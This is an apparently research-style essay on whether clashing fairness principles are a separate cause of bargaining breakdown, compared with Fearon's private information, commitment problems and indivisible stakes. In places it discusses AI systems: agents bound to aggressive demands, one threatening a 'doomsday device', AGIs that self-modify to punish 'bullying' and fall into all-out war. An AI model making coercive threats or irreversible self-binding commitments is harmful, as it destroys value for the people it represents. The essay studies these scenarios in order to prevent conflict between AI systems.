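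Another result in the same study supports the lower figure, 3.8. Cappelen and colleagues calculate that a student with the median weight, dividing 1,000 kroner that ought to be split equally, would prefer to offer 350. A weight of 3.8 implies an offer of about 370, which rounds to 350 because the students chose amounts in steps of 50, while a weight of 7.7 implies about 435.

The students were also playing a dictator game, in which the partner cannot refuse the split. The experiment therefore measured how reluctant people are to take more than their fair share, and people may feel quite differently about being given less.

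The estimate of 6.0 comes from *Estimating the Influence of Fairness on Bargaining Behavior* (De Bruyn and Bolton, 2008), which did study negotiations. In experiments the paper's model had not been fitted to, it accounted for 95% of the variation in average first offers but only a little more than half of the variation in refusals, the behaviour that matters most here.

A broader set of studies also suggests a lower weight. In *Meta-Analysis of Distributional Preferences Estimates*, Nunnari and Pozzi (2022) combined 289 estimates from 40 articles that used Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt's model, in which a person who gets less than the other party loses some utility for each unit of the gap. The average loss was 0.467 per unit, so the average person would refuse less than about 24% of a sum that ought to be split equally. On Birkeland and Tungodden's scale, this corresponds to an average weight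 of about 3.6, with a 95% interval of about 1.9 to 5.9.

The average person with these claims would therefore probably have some deal available, but people vary widely in how much weight they give fairness. Cappelen and colleagues found that about 35% of their students gave it so little weight that they most often offered nothing, while another 35% mostly did what they thought was fair. Many people have a weight of at least 8, though that is not typical. If we pair people at random using the study's spread of weights, and assume that the same weights govern refusals, roughly three in ten pairs with the executives' claims would have no possible deal.

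### Breakdown before the deals run out

Bargaining can break down even when deals are still possible. In the joint project, A considers a share of 0.8 fair and B considers 0.5 fair. If bargaining breaks down, A gets 0.2 of the total and B gets 0.05. We can apply the same utility function if we treat the money each partner takes back as the utility of breakdown, which Birkeland and Tungodden's general assumptions allow.

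If both partners have a weight of 8, A's reservation share is about 1,163 and B's is about 634. These add up to about 1,797, less than the 2,000 to be divided, so both partners prefer many deals to a breakdown, such as 1,250 for A and 750 for B. Such deals disappear only when the weight exceeds about 16.5.

But suppose A asks for 1,600 and B asks for 1,000 in a demand game. A can save the deal only by accepting 1,000, and B only by accepting 400. With a weight of 8, both prefer a breakdown. Neither can do better by changing only their own demand, so these demands are an equilibrium, although they would not be for partners who cared only about money.

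This happens at fairly low weights. B prefers a breakdown to 400 when the weight exceeds about 1.7, and A prefers a breakdown to 1,000 when it exceeds about 3.3. There are therefore three ranges for partners with equal weights:

- Below 3.3, at least one partner would rather yield completely than lose the deal.
- Between 3.3 and 16.5, neither will yield completely, but there are compromises that both prefer to a breakdown.
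- Above 16.5, no compromise is acceptable to both.

The estimates of 3.6, 3.8 and 6.0 all lie in the middle range, although the lowest two are only just inside it. If these estimates apply to the joint project, fairness preferences are usually strong enough for a clash of principles to put a deal at risk, but not strong enough to make one impossible. The partners can still compromise if they are able to adjust their demands, which they cannot do when each makes a single demand at the same time.

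The size of the clash also matters, because partners who want fairness will forgive a small departure from it. When A asks for an equal gain and B asks for half, the gap is only 150, and a deal remains possible unless the weight exceeds about 265.

### What a strong attachment wins

Birkeland and Tungodden also asked who does better when the parties reach a deal, assuming that the result follows the Nash rule applied to utilities that include fairness. If a party is getting less than it considers fair, its share rises when it gives fairness more weight or claims a larger fair share. If each party claims more than half as its fair share, a party that both claims more and gives fairness more weight than the other gets the larger share.

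For example, two parties who care only about money would split it equally. If one comes to believe it deserves three quarters, and gives that belief a weight of 8, its share rises to about 68%. The other party accepts the remaining 32% because it prefers that to nothing, while the first would refuse anything below half. Birkeland and Tungodden suggest that this could explain why groups with little bargaining power, such as some labour unions, develop strong views on fairness.

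The result gives each bargainer a reason to become more attached to a fairness principle that favours them, or to choose a representative who already is. Pretending is not enough under complete information, because the other side knows how much weight the bargainer really places on the principle. But a union can elect a leader who sincerely holds the principle, and a company could train a negotiating agent to have whatever preferences would get the company the best deal.

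Bargaining can break down if both sides put more weight on fairness to gain a larger share. Suppose two parties each claim three quarters of the money and have a weight of 7. They split the money equally, and neither will accept less than about 48.6%. A party that increases its weight can therefore gain at most another 1.4 percentage points. If it increases its weight beyond about 9.2, no deal is acceptable to both parties, and it loses its half. Birkeland gives an example just past this point, in which weights of 10 and 7 lead to a breakdown.

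A stronger attachment to fairness helps a negotiator most against someone who cares little about it. It helps little against someone equally principled, and the risk of breakdown is also greatest there. Birkeland and Tungodden similarly argue that negotiation manuals' advice to focus on fairness can help someone get a better deal, but can prevent a deal if both sides follow it with different principles in mind. They quote the philosopher Jon Elster, who thought that compromise between opposing norms requires the parties to "pour some water in their wine" and let self-interest override honour.

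### A fixed rule

An agent can also refuse a deal without wanting fairness. A delegate with orders to reject anything below 1,600 may think the orders foolish and still follow them. Likewise, training may leave an AI system with a habit of rejecting certain offers, even if nobody intended it and the habit serves no purpose in the current negotiation.

Torges, in *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict*, describes several ways an AI system could come to refuse such a deal. It might imitate people who refuse unfair offers, or learn to refuse because doing so earned it more reward in training. Torges also points out that a system usually performs well with partners like those it met in training, since failed deals would have lowered its reward. If every partner in training followed proportional division, A could refuse anything less than 1,600 without losing deals, and would start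 to lose them only when it met a partner that had learned a different rule.

*Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026) reports that several studies have found that language models refuse low offers in the ultimatum game unless explicitly told to act as purely rational maximisers. This suggests that their rule for refusing offers depends on their instructions, although a model told to act as a maximiser might only be playing a role.

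*Sparks of Rationality* (2026) provides some evidence of imitation. Sadness and disgust make people more likely to refuse unfair offers, and prompts designed to induce these emotions had the same effect on most of the models it tested. The paper suggests that the models may respond this way because their training data describe the human results so well. It also notes that refusal is rational for anyone whose utility includes fairness or self-respect, so the behaviour is also compatible with the first explanation.

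### Refusal as a way to deter exploitation

Someone who cares only about money may refuse a low offer to discourage future ones. Suppose B will work with a series of partners like A, and each can find out what B accepted before. If B accepts 400, later partners will also ask for 1,600. If B refuses and later partners therefore ask for only 1,000, B loses 300 once but gains 600 in every later deal, so B is ahead after the next one.

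Refusing a deal can earn B better offers later only if others can learn about the refusal or predict it in some other way. Otherwise, B loses what the deal offered and gets nothing in return. In *Fairness versus reason in the ultimatum game*, Nowak, Page and Sigmund (2000) used an evolutionary model to show that fair behaviour spreads if proposers can get some information about which offers a responder has accepted in the past. They conclude that fairness, like cooperation, is linked to reputation.

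A policy of refusing offers below a set minimum to deter exploitation does the most damage when both partners have one. A refuses less than 1,600, and B refuses less than 1,000. Each may realise that the other is sincere and not trying to exploit anyone. But if A made an exception for everyone who sincerely believed in equal division, other partners would have a reason to claim the same belief. A therefore has some reason to refuse even a partner whose belief is sincere.

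*Cooperative Oracles*, which formalises an idea of the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, separates this kind of refusal from the agent's preferences. Each player has a utility function and a "fair set" of outcomes in which the player does not feel exploited. A player can therefore prefer a deal to no deal and still refuse it because it lies outside the fair set. The player need not refuse every unfair offer, since accepting them with a fixed probability can also deter exploitation.

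If deterrence is the motive, refusals should become rarer as the last round of a repeated game approaches, because fewer later offers remain to influence. *Modeling Earth-Scale Human-Like Societies with One Billion Agents* (2025) reports a similar pattern among 300 pairs of language-model agents that played ten rounds of the ultimatum game. Refusals peaked at 19% in the seventh round and fell to about 2% by the end, even though the average offer fell from 40.0 in the first round to 26.9 in the last. This fits deterrence better than an unchanging rule or a constant dislike of low offers. However, experiments with people have produced similar results, so the agents may have been copying human behaviour without that motive.

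### Expecting the other to yield

A party may also hold out because it expects the other to yield. Suppose A can either ask for 1,600 or yield to B's demand for 1,000, which would also leave A with 1,000. Asking for 1,600 gets A that amount if B yields and 400 if B does not, so it is worthwhile if A thinks B is more than 50% likely to yield. B gets 1,000 if A yields, 400 if B yields, and 100 if bargaining breaks down. By holding out, B could therefore gain 600 or lose 300, so B should ask for 1,000 if A is more than one third likely to yield.

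Two agents can easily each expect the other to give way, and the deal then fails because both are too optimistic. Belief in a fairness principle can encourage this optimism. If A thinks proportional division is obviously right, A may expect B to accept it eventually, while B expects A to accept equal division.

The partners can fail to reach a deal even when each knows how often the other yields. If A yields exactly one third of the time and B half the time, neither can do better on average by changing how often they yield. Game theorists call this a mixed equilibrium. Neither knows what the other will do this time, so they both hold out in one third of cases, and in one sixth they both yield and leave 600 unclaimed.

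Holding out for longer can make sense if the parties expect to deal with each other again. Torges notes that a party may be willing to give up a deal in one round if that makes the other accept a better arrangement in later ones. A loses 600 in each round that A holds out instead of accepting 1,000, and gains 600 in each later round if B gives in. One later round on A's terms would then make up for one round of deadlock. But the longer both hold out, the more rounds the eventual winner needs to recover the losses, and if B never gives in, A would have done better to yield at the start.

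### When breakdown is a loss by the agents' own standards

A and B always lose 1,500 between them when bargaining breaks down. The breakdown is also a loss by their own standards only if both preferred some other outcome, which is the test Clifton uses.

The refusal is easiest to explain when each partner expected the other to yield. A preferred 1,000 to 400, and B preferred 400 to 100. Both wanted a deal, and each would have accepted the other's terms if they had known the other would not move.

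Partners who refuse a deal to deter exploitation also lose by their own standards, because both would prefer a compromise that nobody else learned about. But if every deal becomes public, B has to count the effect on later partners as well as the 300 gained today, and may prefer a breakdown to a bad precedent. Even then, both would be better off with a compromise that did not encourage others to exploit them, if they could find one.

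Whether a breakdown is a loss for an agent that follows a fixed rule depends on what we take its standards to be. If the agent wants money and follows the rule only out of habit or under orders, it loses by its own standards. If it cares only about the rule, the breakdown is not a loss by its standards, and the agent resembles Clifton's "unforgiving" agent. In both cases, a company that sent the agent to negotiate for money loses that money, even if the agent loses nothing it cares about.

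Why partners who want fairness refuse a deal depends on how much they want it. In the joint project, if both give fairness the same weight, between 3.3 and 16.5, they may both stick to their principles and still wish they had found a compromise. Above 16.5, there is no deal that both prefer to a breakdown, so the breakdown is not a loss by their own standards, even though it leaves them 1,500 poorer.

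## How it differs from private information, commitment problems and indivisible stakes

Each of Fearon's three explanations (private information, commitment problems and indivisible stakes) involves an obstacle to agreement. We can test each one on the joint project by removing the obstacle and seeing whether A and B then settle. A asks for the proportional share of 1,600 and B asks for half, so their claims total 2,600 when only 2,000 is available.

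The result depends on how firmly A and B insist on their own principles. Strict partners refuse, for whatever reason, anything below what their own principle gives them, which is 1,600 for A and 1,000 for B. Flexible partners have the fairness weight of 8 used earlier, so A will go down to about 1,163 and B to about 634, but each would rather have no deal than accept the other's terms in full.

### Private information

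A party has private information when it knows something relevant that the other does not, such as how strong its army is or how much it is willing to suffer. In Fearon's account, this leads to war only when the party also has a reason to misrepresent what it knows, because otherwise the other side could just ask.

Powell sets out the mechanism in a single-offer model. Two states dispute a territory worth 100. The defender offers the challenger a share, and the challenger either accepts it or fights. If they fight, the challenger wins the whole territory with probability *p*, and the war destroys a fraction *d* of its value. War is worth *p*(1 − *d*) of the territory to the challenger and (1 − *p*)(1 − *d*) to the defender. Goldstein's *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* illustrates the model with even odds and a loss of one fifth, which makes war worth 40 to each side.

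A defender who knows this offers 40 and keeps 60, which is 20 more than it would expect from war, because fighting would destroy 20. The gain is the same however strong the challenger is. If the challenger would win nine times out of ten, the defender has to offer 72, but it keeps 28 instead of the 8 it could expect from fighting. In this model, a side that knows the other's war value always prefers offering that amount to fighting.

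Now suppose the defender does not know whether the challenger's chance of winning is 50% or 75%. War is worth 40 to a weaker challenger and 60 to a stronger one, so the defender has two sensible offers, 40 and 60.

- An offer of 60 satisfies either kind of challenger, and the defender keeps 40 for certain.
- An offer of 40 satisfies only the weaker kind, and the defender keeps 60. The stronger kind fights, which leaves the defender with a one-in-four chance of 80, worth 20.

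If the defender is 70% sure that the challenger is weak, the lower offer is worth 0.7 × 60 + 0.3 × 20 = 48 on average. That is more than the guaranteed 40 from the higher offer, so the defender makes the lower offer and accepts a 30% risk of war.

The defender cannot learn the challenger's strength by asking, because a weak challenger would also claim to be strong, since it would gain 20 if the defender believed it. Fearon proved for a similar model that announcements with no direct effect on either side's payoffs change neither the demand nor the risk of war, provided the side making the demand does not choose its demand at random. An announcement is informative only if a weaker state would lose more than it gained by making it. Mobilising troops can meet that condition, but partly because it creates a real danger of war.

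Fearon's example of hidden strength is the Russo-Japanese War, which began in 1904. Russian leaders thought they would almost certainly win, while the Japanese chief of staff put Japan's chances at fifty-fifty. Japan had better intelligence and knew how much its army had improved. But the Russians had no reason to believe Japan's assurances, and explaining how Japan planned to win might have spoiled the plan.

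Private information stops causing war once both sides can verify the facts. In the joint project, A and B already have complete information. Even if each also knew the least the other would accept, strict partners would still fail to agree. B would have to offer 1,600 to satisfy A, and B refuses to take the remaining 400. Powell's defender can always offer the challenger's minimum and still keep its own, because both sides' minimums are their payoffs from war, which add up to less than the total whenever war destroys something. The strict partners' minimums add up to 2,600, which is more than the 2,000 available.

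For flexible partners, reaching a deal can depend on the bargaining procedure. If B knows A's minimum and can make one final offer, B can offer about 1,165 and keep 835, and both will prefer that to no deal. If they must name their demands at the same time, B's knowledge of A's minimum does not guarantee a deal, because demands of 1,600 and 1,000 are still an equilibrium.

Powell objects more broadly to explanations based on private information because some conflicts grow more likely as the parties learn about each other. After Hitler occupied what remained of Czechoslovakia, Britain became increasingly confident that it faced an adversary it was unwilling to satisfy. Powell also cites a count showing that 70 of the 123 civil wars that began between 1945 and 1999 lasted at least five years, although fighters usually learn each other's strength and resolve sooner than that. Powell looks to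 commitment problems instead. A clash of principles could also persist after the parties had learned about each other, so a conflict that continues once uncertainty is gone is evidence against private information but does not show which other cause is at work.

### When the principle itself is secret

Normative disagreement is sometimes a form of private information, because A may not know which principle B follows. Suppose A cares only about money and is 70% sure that B believes in proportional division. Asking for 1,600 becomes worthwhile at 50%, so A takes the gamble, as the defender did. If B instead believes in equal division and insists on it, the deal fails. A would have asked for 1,000 had A known B's principle, so private information caused the breakdown, even though the missing fact was about fairness.

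But suppose A is strict and asks for 1,600 even after learning that B will insist on half. The disclosure then changes only A's forecast of breakdown, from a 30% chance to a certainty. Disclosing a principle helps only if someone then yields, which depends on how strictly the parties hold their principles rather than on who knows about them.

Disclosure also has to be believable, since a partner who would in fact accept 400 could gain by claiming to believe in equal division. AI systems may be able to solve this problem by inspecting each other's code. However, the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining* warns that such transparency could make aggressive commitments more credible, and therefore more attractive.

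Refusals that protect a reputation are a borderline case. Fearon classes wars fought for reputation under private information, because states fight them to change what others believe about their hidden costs. If B turns down 400 so that later partners will think B is tough, the refusal depends on those partners being unsure what B would accept, since otherwise they would learn nothing from it.

### Commitment problems

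In a commitment problem, both sides can see a deal that they prefer to fighting, but at least one of them would later have a reason to break it. This can happen even when neither side has private information. Fearon compares the situation to two gunslingers who would both rather live in peace than fight a duel. Each would most like to shoot the other in the back, so without a sheriff neither can trust a truce.

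In another of Fearon's examples, two players can agree on how to divide $100 or pay $20 each to fight for all of it. With even odds, fighting is worth $30 to each, so both prefer any split that gives each of them more than $30. But if whoever attacks first wins three times out of four, a surprise attack is worth $55. No division of $100 gives both players $55, so at least one of them always has a reason to attack, even though both prefer an even split to a fight on equal terms.

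Fearon thinks preventive war, where the problem is that one side is growing stronger, is more common. Suppose a territory yields 100 a year for ten years. A war destroys a fifth of all remaining income, and the winner takes the rest. The declining state would have a 70% chance of winning a war this year, but a 20% chance from next year on.

1. A war now is worth 70% of 800 to the declining state, or 560, and 240 to the rising state.
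2. A promise of 60 a year to the declining state would give it 600 and leave the rising state 400, so both prefer this deal to war.
3. After a year, the rising state can expect 80% of 720 from a war, or 576. That is 64 a year, so it will no longer be content with 40.
4. The declining state can therefore count on at most all of the first year's 100 and 36 a year after that, or 424 in total. It does better by attacking at once.

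Powell derives a general condition from cases like this. Bargaining breaks down when the amount one party could secure by force grows from one period to the next by more than the bargaining surplus. If we ignore any preference for earlier income, what the rising state could secure by force grows here from 240 to 576. This increase of 336 exceeds the surplus, which is 1,000 − 560 − 240 = 200. The same condition covers first strikes, because a state that holds back gives the other side the chance to attack first.

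Fearon points out that the declining state fears the peace it will have to accept once the other state is stronger, even if it never expects an attack. German leaders had this fear about Russia in 1914, although Fearon doubts that it caused the war on its own. Goldstein expects the problem to be severe between AI systems and humanity, because AI capabilities may grow quickly and in jumps. A deal limiting how far AI systems may improve themselves would not easily solve the problem, because any improvement it allowed would shift power again.

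An authority that can enforce contracts removes a commitment problem. If a court could hold the rising state to 60 a year, neither state would have a reason to fight. Now suppose a court will enforce any contract that A and B sign. A drafts one that pays 1,600 and 400, and B drafts one that pays 1,000 each. Both partners would honour either contract, but strict partners never agree on one, so the court has nothing to enforce. The joint project has no commitment problem, because the partners divide the money once and neither gains power over the other afterwards.

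*Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* makes the same distinction for advanced AI systems. In a prisoner's dilemma, each player is tempted to cheat, but both agree that mutual cooperation is better than mutual cheating. A binding promise to cooperate if and only if the other does the same solves the problem. In bargaining, the players may be aiming for different Pareto-optimal outcomes, and such a promise doesn't help until they agree on what each of them should do.

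Goldstein broadens the category further by counting enemies' failure to coordinate on limits to a war as a commitment problem. In Goldstein's example, each side gets 0.4 if both fight a limited war and 0.1 if both fight a total one, but each will fight a total war if it expects the other to. A contract would solve this problem immediately, because both sides want the same one. Fearon even thinks talking should be enough in games of this kind. A and B, by contrast, rank their two contracts in opposite order.

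Powell reports that Fearon later suggested coordination problems as a separate explanation of war, and calls it weak unless a theory explains why the parties would end up at one outcome when both prefer another. That objection has some force for flexible partners. Their principles explain why they open at 1,600 and 1,000, but not why they would stay there if they could talk, since both would prefer 1,250 and 750. The objection is weaker for strict partners because they would not accept that compromise.

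### Commitment races

The power to make binding commitments can also cause breakdowns. *The Commitment Races problem* considers agents who choose purely by expected consequences. Such agents give in to a commitment they have learned about if resisting it would leave them worse off, and they want to commit first so that others give in to them. In the game of Chicken, two drivers head towards each other, and the first to throw out the steering wheel wins because the other then has to swerve, but if both throw it out at the same moment, they crash.

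Suppose A and B care only about money. If A makes a binding demand for 1,600 and B hears of it before making one, B takes the remaining 400. If B is first with a binding demand for 1,000, A takes the other 1,000. Each therefore gets 600 more by going first than by going second. If both bind themselves before hearing from the other, their demands total 2,600 and they get 400 and 100, as in the clash of principles.

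DiGiovanni's *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* describes a case in which two AI systems each bind a successor to demand 60% of a resource, and each can check what the other has done only after a delay. As a precaution, each system could make its demand revocable if it conflicts with the other's. DiGiovanni notes that an opponent who knows of this clause can exploit it by demanding more, so both systems may prefer to leave it out.

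A race differs from ordinary private information because each side is uncertain about a choice that the other is making at the same time. *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* explains that an agent who waits to see the other's demand loses the chance to influence it, so each may prefer to choose without looking. The paper therefore treats this uncertainty as a source of conflict separate from private information.

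Principles can clash without a race to commit. Suppose the strict partners meet every week for a year and can bind themselves only by signing the final contract. A has always worked in firms that pay owners in proportion to their stakes, and B grew up in a family that shared everything equally. They explain this to each other at the first meeting, but at the end of the year they still have no contract. Neither adopted their principle to pressure the other, and neither can gain by hurrying, because a binding demand for 1,600 would only lead B to walk away.

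Flexible partners can have both incompatible fairness norms and a commitment problem. If A is first to make a binding demand for 1,360, B will accept the remaining 640. If B is first with a demand for 830, A will accept 1,170. Each gains by committing first, but if they commit at the same moment, their demands total 2,190, which is more than the 2,000 available. Both sincerely believe in their principles, but they could have bridged their difference if they had not rushed to commit.

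Demands can also be incompatible when only one side is acting on a principle. In another of DiGiovanni's examples, two AI systems negotiate over whose values a successor will have. One demands 50%, which it considers fair, and the other demands 80% and threatens to trigger a doomsday device if refused. Together they demand 130% of what is available, as A and B did. But the second system is only trying to get more, so this is not a normative disagreement.

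### Indivisible stakes

Some prizes cannot be divided. Fearon mentions the dispute over which prince should take the Spanish throne, which helped cause the Franco-Prussian War. Suppose a prize worth 100 must go entirely to one of two states, and war is worth 40 to each. Whichever state does not get the prize gets nothing and would rather fight, so there seems to be no peaceful settlement.

Fearon accepted that indivisible stakes can in principle cause war but doubted that they explain many wars. States can often compensate each other with money, as the United States did when it bought Louisiana from France and Alaska from Russia. They can also link the dispute to another issue, take turns or draw lots. Fearon notes that Mafia bosses have apparently avoided wars between families by using lotteries to allocate construction contracts.

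Powell turned the lottery into a general argument. War over an indivisible prize works like a lottery, except that fighting destroys some of the prize's value. If the states instead draw lots with the same odds that war would give them, their expected payoffs rise from *p*(1 − *d*) and (1 − *p*)(1 − *d*) to *p* and 1 − *p*. In the example, each side's payoff rises from 40 to 50. Both states therefore prefer the draw whenever fighting would destroy value, so an agreement that both prefer to war exists even when the prize is indivisible.

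The loser of the draw may still refuse to hand over the prize, because it has just received nothing and could expect 40 from a war. Powell compares the draw to arbitration, which saves two companies the cost of a trial only if the loser cannot go to court afterwards. On this view, indivisibility is a commitment problem, which leaves two explanations on Fearon's list.

The joint project pays out money, which A and B can divide to the last unit, so indivisibility does not contribute to the original clash. To see whether a lottery would help, suppose the project instead produces a single machine worth 2,000 to either partner. They cannot share or sell it, and neither has cash to compensate the other. A court will enforce the result of any lottery.

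In expected value, any draw that gives A more than a 20% chance and B more than a 5% chance is better for both than taking back their contributions. But they still have to agree on the odds. Equal division gives each partner 50%, equal gain gives A 57.5%, and proportional division gives A 80%. If A insists on 80% and B on 50%, their demands add up to 130%, and they have the same conflict over the odds that they had over the money.

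Powell's argument needs only one draw that both states prefer to war, and a draw with the same odds as the war is enough. But in the example above, both states gain from any draw that gives the challenger between a 40% and a 60% chance of winning. A challenger that believes it has a historic right to the territory may hold out for 60%, while a defender that believes the same of itself offers 40%. *Responses* makes a similar point about a "mock fight", in which two sides share the stakes according to their chances of winning. Many deals, including this one, are better for both sides than fighting, and each side will prefer some of the others to the mock fight. In the joint project, A and B have no war whose odds they could copy.

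Principles can also make a prize look indivisible when it is not. A party that says a prize cannot be divided may mean only that dividing it would be wrong. Powell cites work by Goddard, who argues that whether a territory appears indivisible depends on how the parties justify their claims to it while they bargain. Fearon observes that two candidates could in theory have taken turns as king of Spain, but that this would have broken too many conventions and norms to be workable.

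### Telling the causes apart

The table lists a sign of each cause and the change that would remove it. If one cause alone is responsible for a breakdown, removing it should let the parties settle. The last column gives the result for the strict partners.

| Suspected cause | What to look for | Change that removes it | Do strict partners settle? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private information | A party would have made a different demand if it had known the facts | Let both verify the payoffs and the least each will accept | No, because their minimums add up to 2,600 |
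| Commitment problem | Both want the same deal but expect someone to break it | Have a court enforce any contract | No, because neither signs the other's contract |
| Commitment race | Each could gain by making a binding demand first | Allow no binding demands until both have seen what the other wants | No, because neither was relying on being first |
| Indivisible stakes | Both would accept a part of the prize, or a fair substitute, if there were one | Allow cash payments or a binding lottery | No, because money is already divisible and a lottery needs agreed odds |
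| Clash of principles | Each knows what the other will accept and still refuses it | Give both the same principle | Yes, at whatever division that principle recommends |

Enforcement and divisibility make no difference to flexible partners either, since they already have both. But if they know each other's minimums and can revise their demands, they have good reason to settle somewhere between 1,163 and 1,366 for A. Giving them the same principle would also produce a deal. They fail to agree only when they hold different principles and the procedure stops them from adjusting their demands, so blaming only one of the two is misleading.

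The tests can also give different answers at different times. *The Commitment Races problem* describes two artificial general intelligences that think briefly about game theory and then modify themselves to punish anyone who bullies them. The first defines bullying as demanding more than the Nash solution, and the second as demanding more than the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution. Many years later they meet, learn about each other and end up in an all-out war.

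In the version of the joint project where B is risk-averse, an agent bound to the Nash rule in A's position and one bound to the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule in B's position together demand only about 73 more than is available. If they had met before binding themselves, either would have given up 73 to save a deal worth hundreds more to it than a breakdown. If both had bound themselves to the Nash rule, their demands would have been compatible even though they committed before meeting.

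By the time the parties meet, however, it is too late to slow them down. They know everything about each other, they could sign an enforceable contract, and neither can gain by moving first. Someone who applied the tests at that point would find only a clash of principles and miss the race in which the parties bound themselves years earlier.

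## Whether it is a cause of its own

Researchers disagree about whether incompatible fairness norms are a separate cause of bargaining breakdown. Some have classified them differently from one publication to the next.

### How the classification developed

Jon Elster described this kind of failure before most of the work on rational conflict appeared. In *Bargaining and social norms* (1989), a chapter on wage bargaining in his book *The Cement of Society*, he says that when many agreements are possible, a norm of fair division can help by singling one out, for example when workers and shareholders divide a firm's earnings. But when different norms favour different groups, people who believe in a norm become self-righteous, and talks can reach an impasse. Elster thinks parties who rely only on credible threats are sometimes more likely to agree, and even suggests a social norm against appealing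 to norms of distribution.

According to van Zetten's *What's Wrong with Social Norms?* (2020), Elster saw a fundamental contrast between acting rationally and conforming to a social norm. He did not regard such an impasse as a failure of rational bargaining. Fearon's list, published six years after Elster's book, covers only rational explanations, so on Elster's view a clash of norms would not belong on it.

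Early work on conflict between AI systems started from Fearon's list. Clifton (2020), in *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence*, set aside indivisible stakes for the reason Powell gave. Clifton's example was two countries that allocate a territory by a draw from a war simulator they both trust. That left private information and commitment problems as the most plausible reasons for rational agents to fight. Clifton mentioned that players in Chicken may crash because they have not coordinated on an equilibrium, but did not add this to the list. Clifton also warned that some AI systems may follow a complicated set of heuristics that is hard to express as a utility function, so theories of rational conflict may not describe them well.

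Two publications from 2021 singled out clashing principles as a cause of bargaining breakdown. Torges argued that even a superintelligent Kennedy and a superintelligent Khrushchev could not have been sure of avoiding war in the Cuban Missile Crisis, because some incompatibilities have little to do with bargaining skill. Agents may use different rules to decide which agreements are acceptable. They may also start from different beliefs, so one side considers its threat credible while the other thinks it is a bluff. In both cases several standards are reasonable, and agents cannot choose among them by rationality alone.

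Stastny and colleagues likewise extended normative disagreement to differences over what a reasonable agent should believe. They contrasted such disagreement with social dilemmas such as the prisoner's dilemma, where the difficulty is the temptation to cheat. Asymmetric Bach or Stravinsky has no such temptation, because neither player gains by going to a different concert from the other.

A year later, Clifton, Samuel Martin and Anthony DiGiovanni published a taxonomy that no longer had the separate entry. It appeared in a series introduced by the Center on Long-Term Risk's *When does technical work to reduce AGI conflict make a difference?* The introduction calls the list of causes exhaustive for rational agents. The list includes private information, commitment problems, miscoordination and conflict-prone preferences such as spite. A clash of principles would fall under miscoordination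 if both agents preferred some deal to no deal, and under conflict-prone preferences if they did not. The introduction cites the 2021 paper on normative disagreement as work on "incompatible commitments". Clifton was an author of that paper too, so the taxonomy probably reflects a choice about how to classify the failure, not a doubt that it happens.

### The argument against a separate cause

The 2022 taxonomy suggests the following argument.

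1. An explanation of breakdown has to show why the agents ended up with one outcome when they all preferred another.
2. If the agents want fairness strongly enough, no deal is better for both by their own standards, so there is nothing to explain.
3. If an agent follows a fixed rule, it is not choosing its best response, so the failure is one of rationality.
4. If an agent wrongly expects the other to yield, the failure is miscoordination.
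5. If an agent refuses in order to deter exploitation, it is protecting a reputation or keeping a commitment, and both are already on the list.
6. Agents have no other reasons to insist on a principle, so no cases remain for a separate cause to explain.

The first premise is Fearon's standard, which is narrower than the practical concern behind the taxonomy. The Center on Long-Term Risk uses "conflict" to mean conflict that human observers consider costly. If two AI agents destroy a surplus of 1,500 because each prefers that to a deal it considers unfair, the people who wanted the money still need to know why they lost it.

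The second premise applies only to strong preferences. In the joint project, partners whose weight on fairness is between 3.3 and 16.5 can get stuck at demands of 1,600 and 1,000 even though both would prefer a compromise such as 1,275 and 725, and this deadlock still needs explaining.

Even above 16.5, where no deal is acceptable to both sides, calling the preferences conflict-prone is misleading. Suppose half of a population believes strictly in proportional division and half in equal division, and we pair people at random, one as the large contributor and one as the small. A deal fails only when the large contributor believes in proportional division and the small contributor in equal division, which happens in 25% of pairs. If 90% of the population believes in proportional division, 9% of pairs fail. If everyone does, no pair fails, even though people hold their beliefs just as strictly.

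Spite differs because a spiteful person blocks a deal with every partner, while a strict believer in proportional division does so only with partners who hold a conflicting principle. If half the population would rather hurt their partner than accept any deal, 75% of pairs fail to reach one, and if 90% would, 99% fail.

The third premise is right about the agent at the moment it refuses. But irrationality alone does not explain why one pair fails when two agents that shared a fixed rule would have reached a deal. Whoever installed the rules may also have acted rationally. Suppose A and B are AI agents, and each company chooses its agent's principle without knowing the other company's choice. The table shows what the companies earn, with A's company first.

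| | B follows equal division | B follows proportional division |
|---|---|---|
| **A follows equal division** | 1,000, 1,000 | 1,000, 400 |
| **A follows proportional division** | 400, 100 | 1,600, 400 |

Each company does best by choosing the same principle as the other, but they disagree about which one it should be. This is an asymmetric Bach or Stravinsky game, and Torges models the choices of AI developers in a similar way. Both companies can guess sensibly and still end up with 400 and 100. Someone who denies that incompatible fairness norms are a separate cause could fairly call that miscoordination.

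The fourth premise is correct, but miscoordination can have very different sources. In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) trained one language model on American driving rules, under which drivers move right for an emergency vehicle, and another on Indian rules, under which they move left. The models failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for models without this training. Neither model stood to gain from choosing one side over the other, so one message could have resolved the mismatch. In the bargaining case, if A announces a demand for 1,600, the two sides still disagree unless B gives way.

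Powell found that coordination explanations lack a reason why the parties end up at an outcome they both dislike. Different principles can also supply that reason. If each party believes its own principle is right and expects the other to accept it, their disagreement over principles causes the miscoordination.

Refusals meant to deter exploitation do not fit neatly into the existing list of causes. Only later partners lack information, so telling A and B more about each other would not help. If A and B have each committed to a minimum, their commitments are incompatible only because the minimums come from different fairness principles.

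The argument is therefore mostly right about why agents refuse, but it does not explain why their demands are incompatible. A's refusal to go below 1,600 does not prevent a deal when B asks for 400.

### The case for a separate cause

Different fairness principles, combined with the parties' insistence on them, can count as a cause of their own. An opponent could object that the principles have no effect unless the parties insist on them, but Fearon's causes are combinations too. Private information leads to war only if someone also has a reason to misrepresent it, and a shift in power leads to war only if nobody can enforce a promise.

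Those who consider incompatible fairness norms a separate cause of bargaining breakdown can also argue that these breakdowns follow from the content of the principles, become more likely as the situation becomes more lopsided, persist despite disclosure and enforceable contracts, and need a different remedy. How well each claim holds depends on why the agents refuse a deal.

| Why the agents refuse | Does the content of the principles matter? | Does asymmetry make failure more likely? | Does the failure survive disclosure and contracts? | Would a shared principle prevent it? |
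|---|---|---|---|---|
| They want fairness | Yes | Yes | Yes if they want it very strongly, otherwise only if they cannot revise their demands | Yes |
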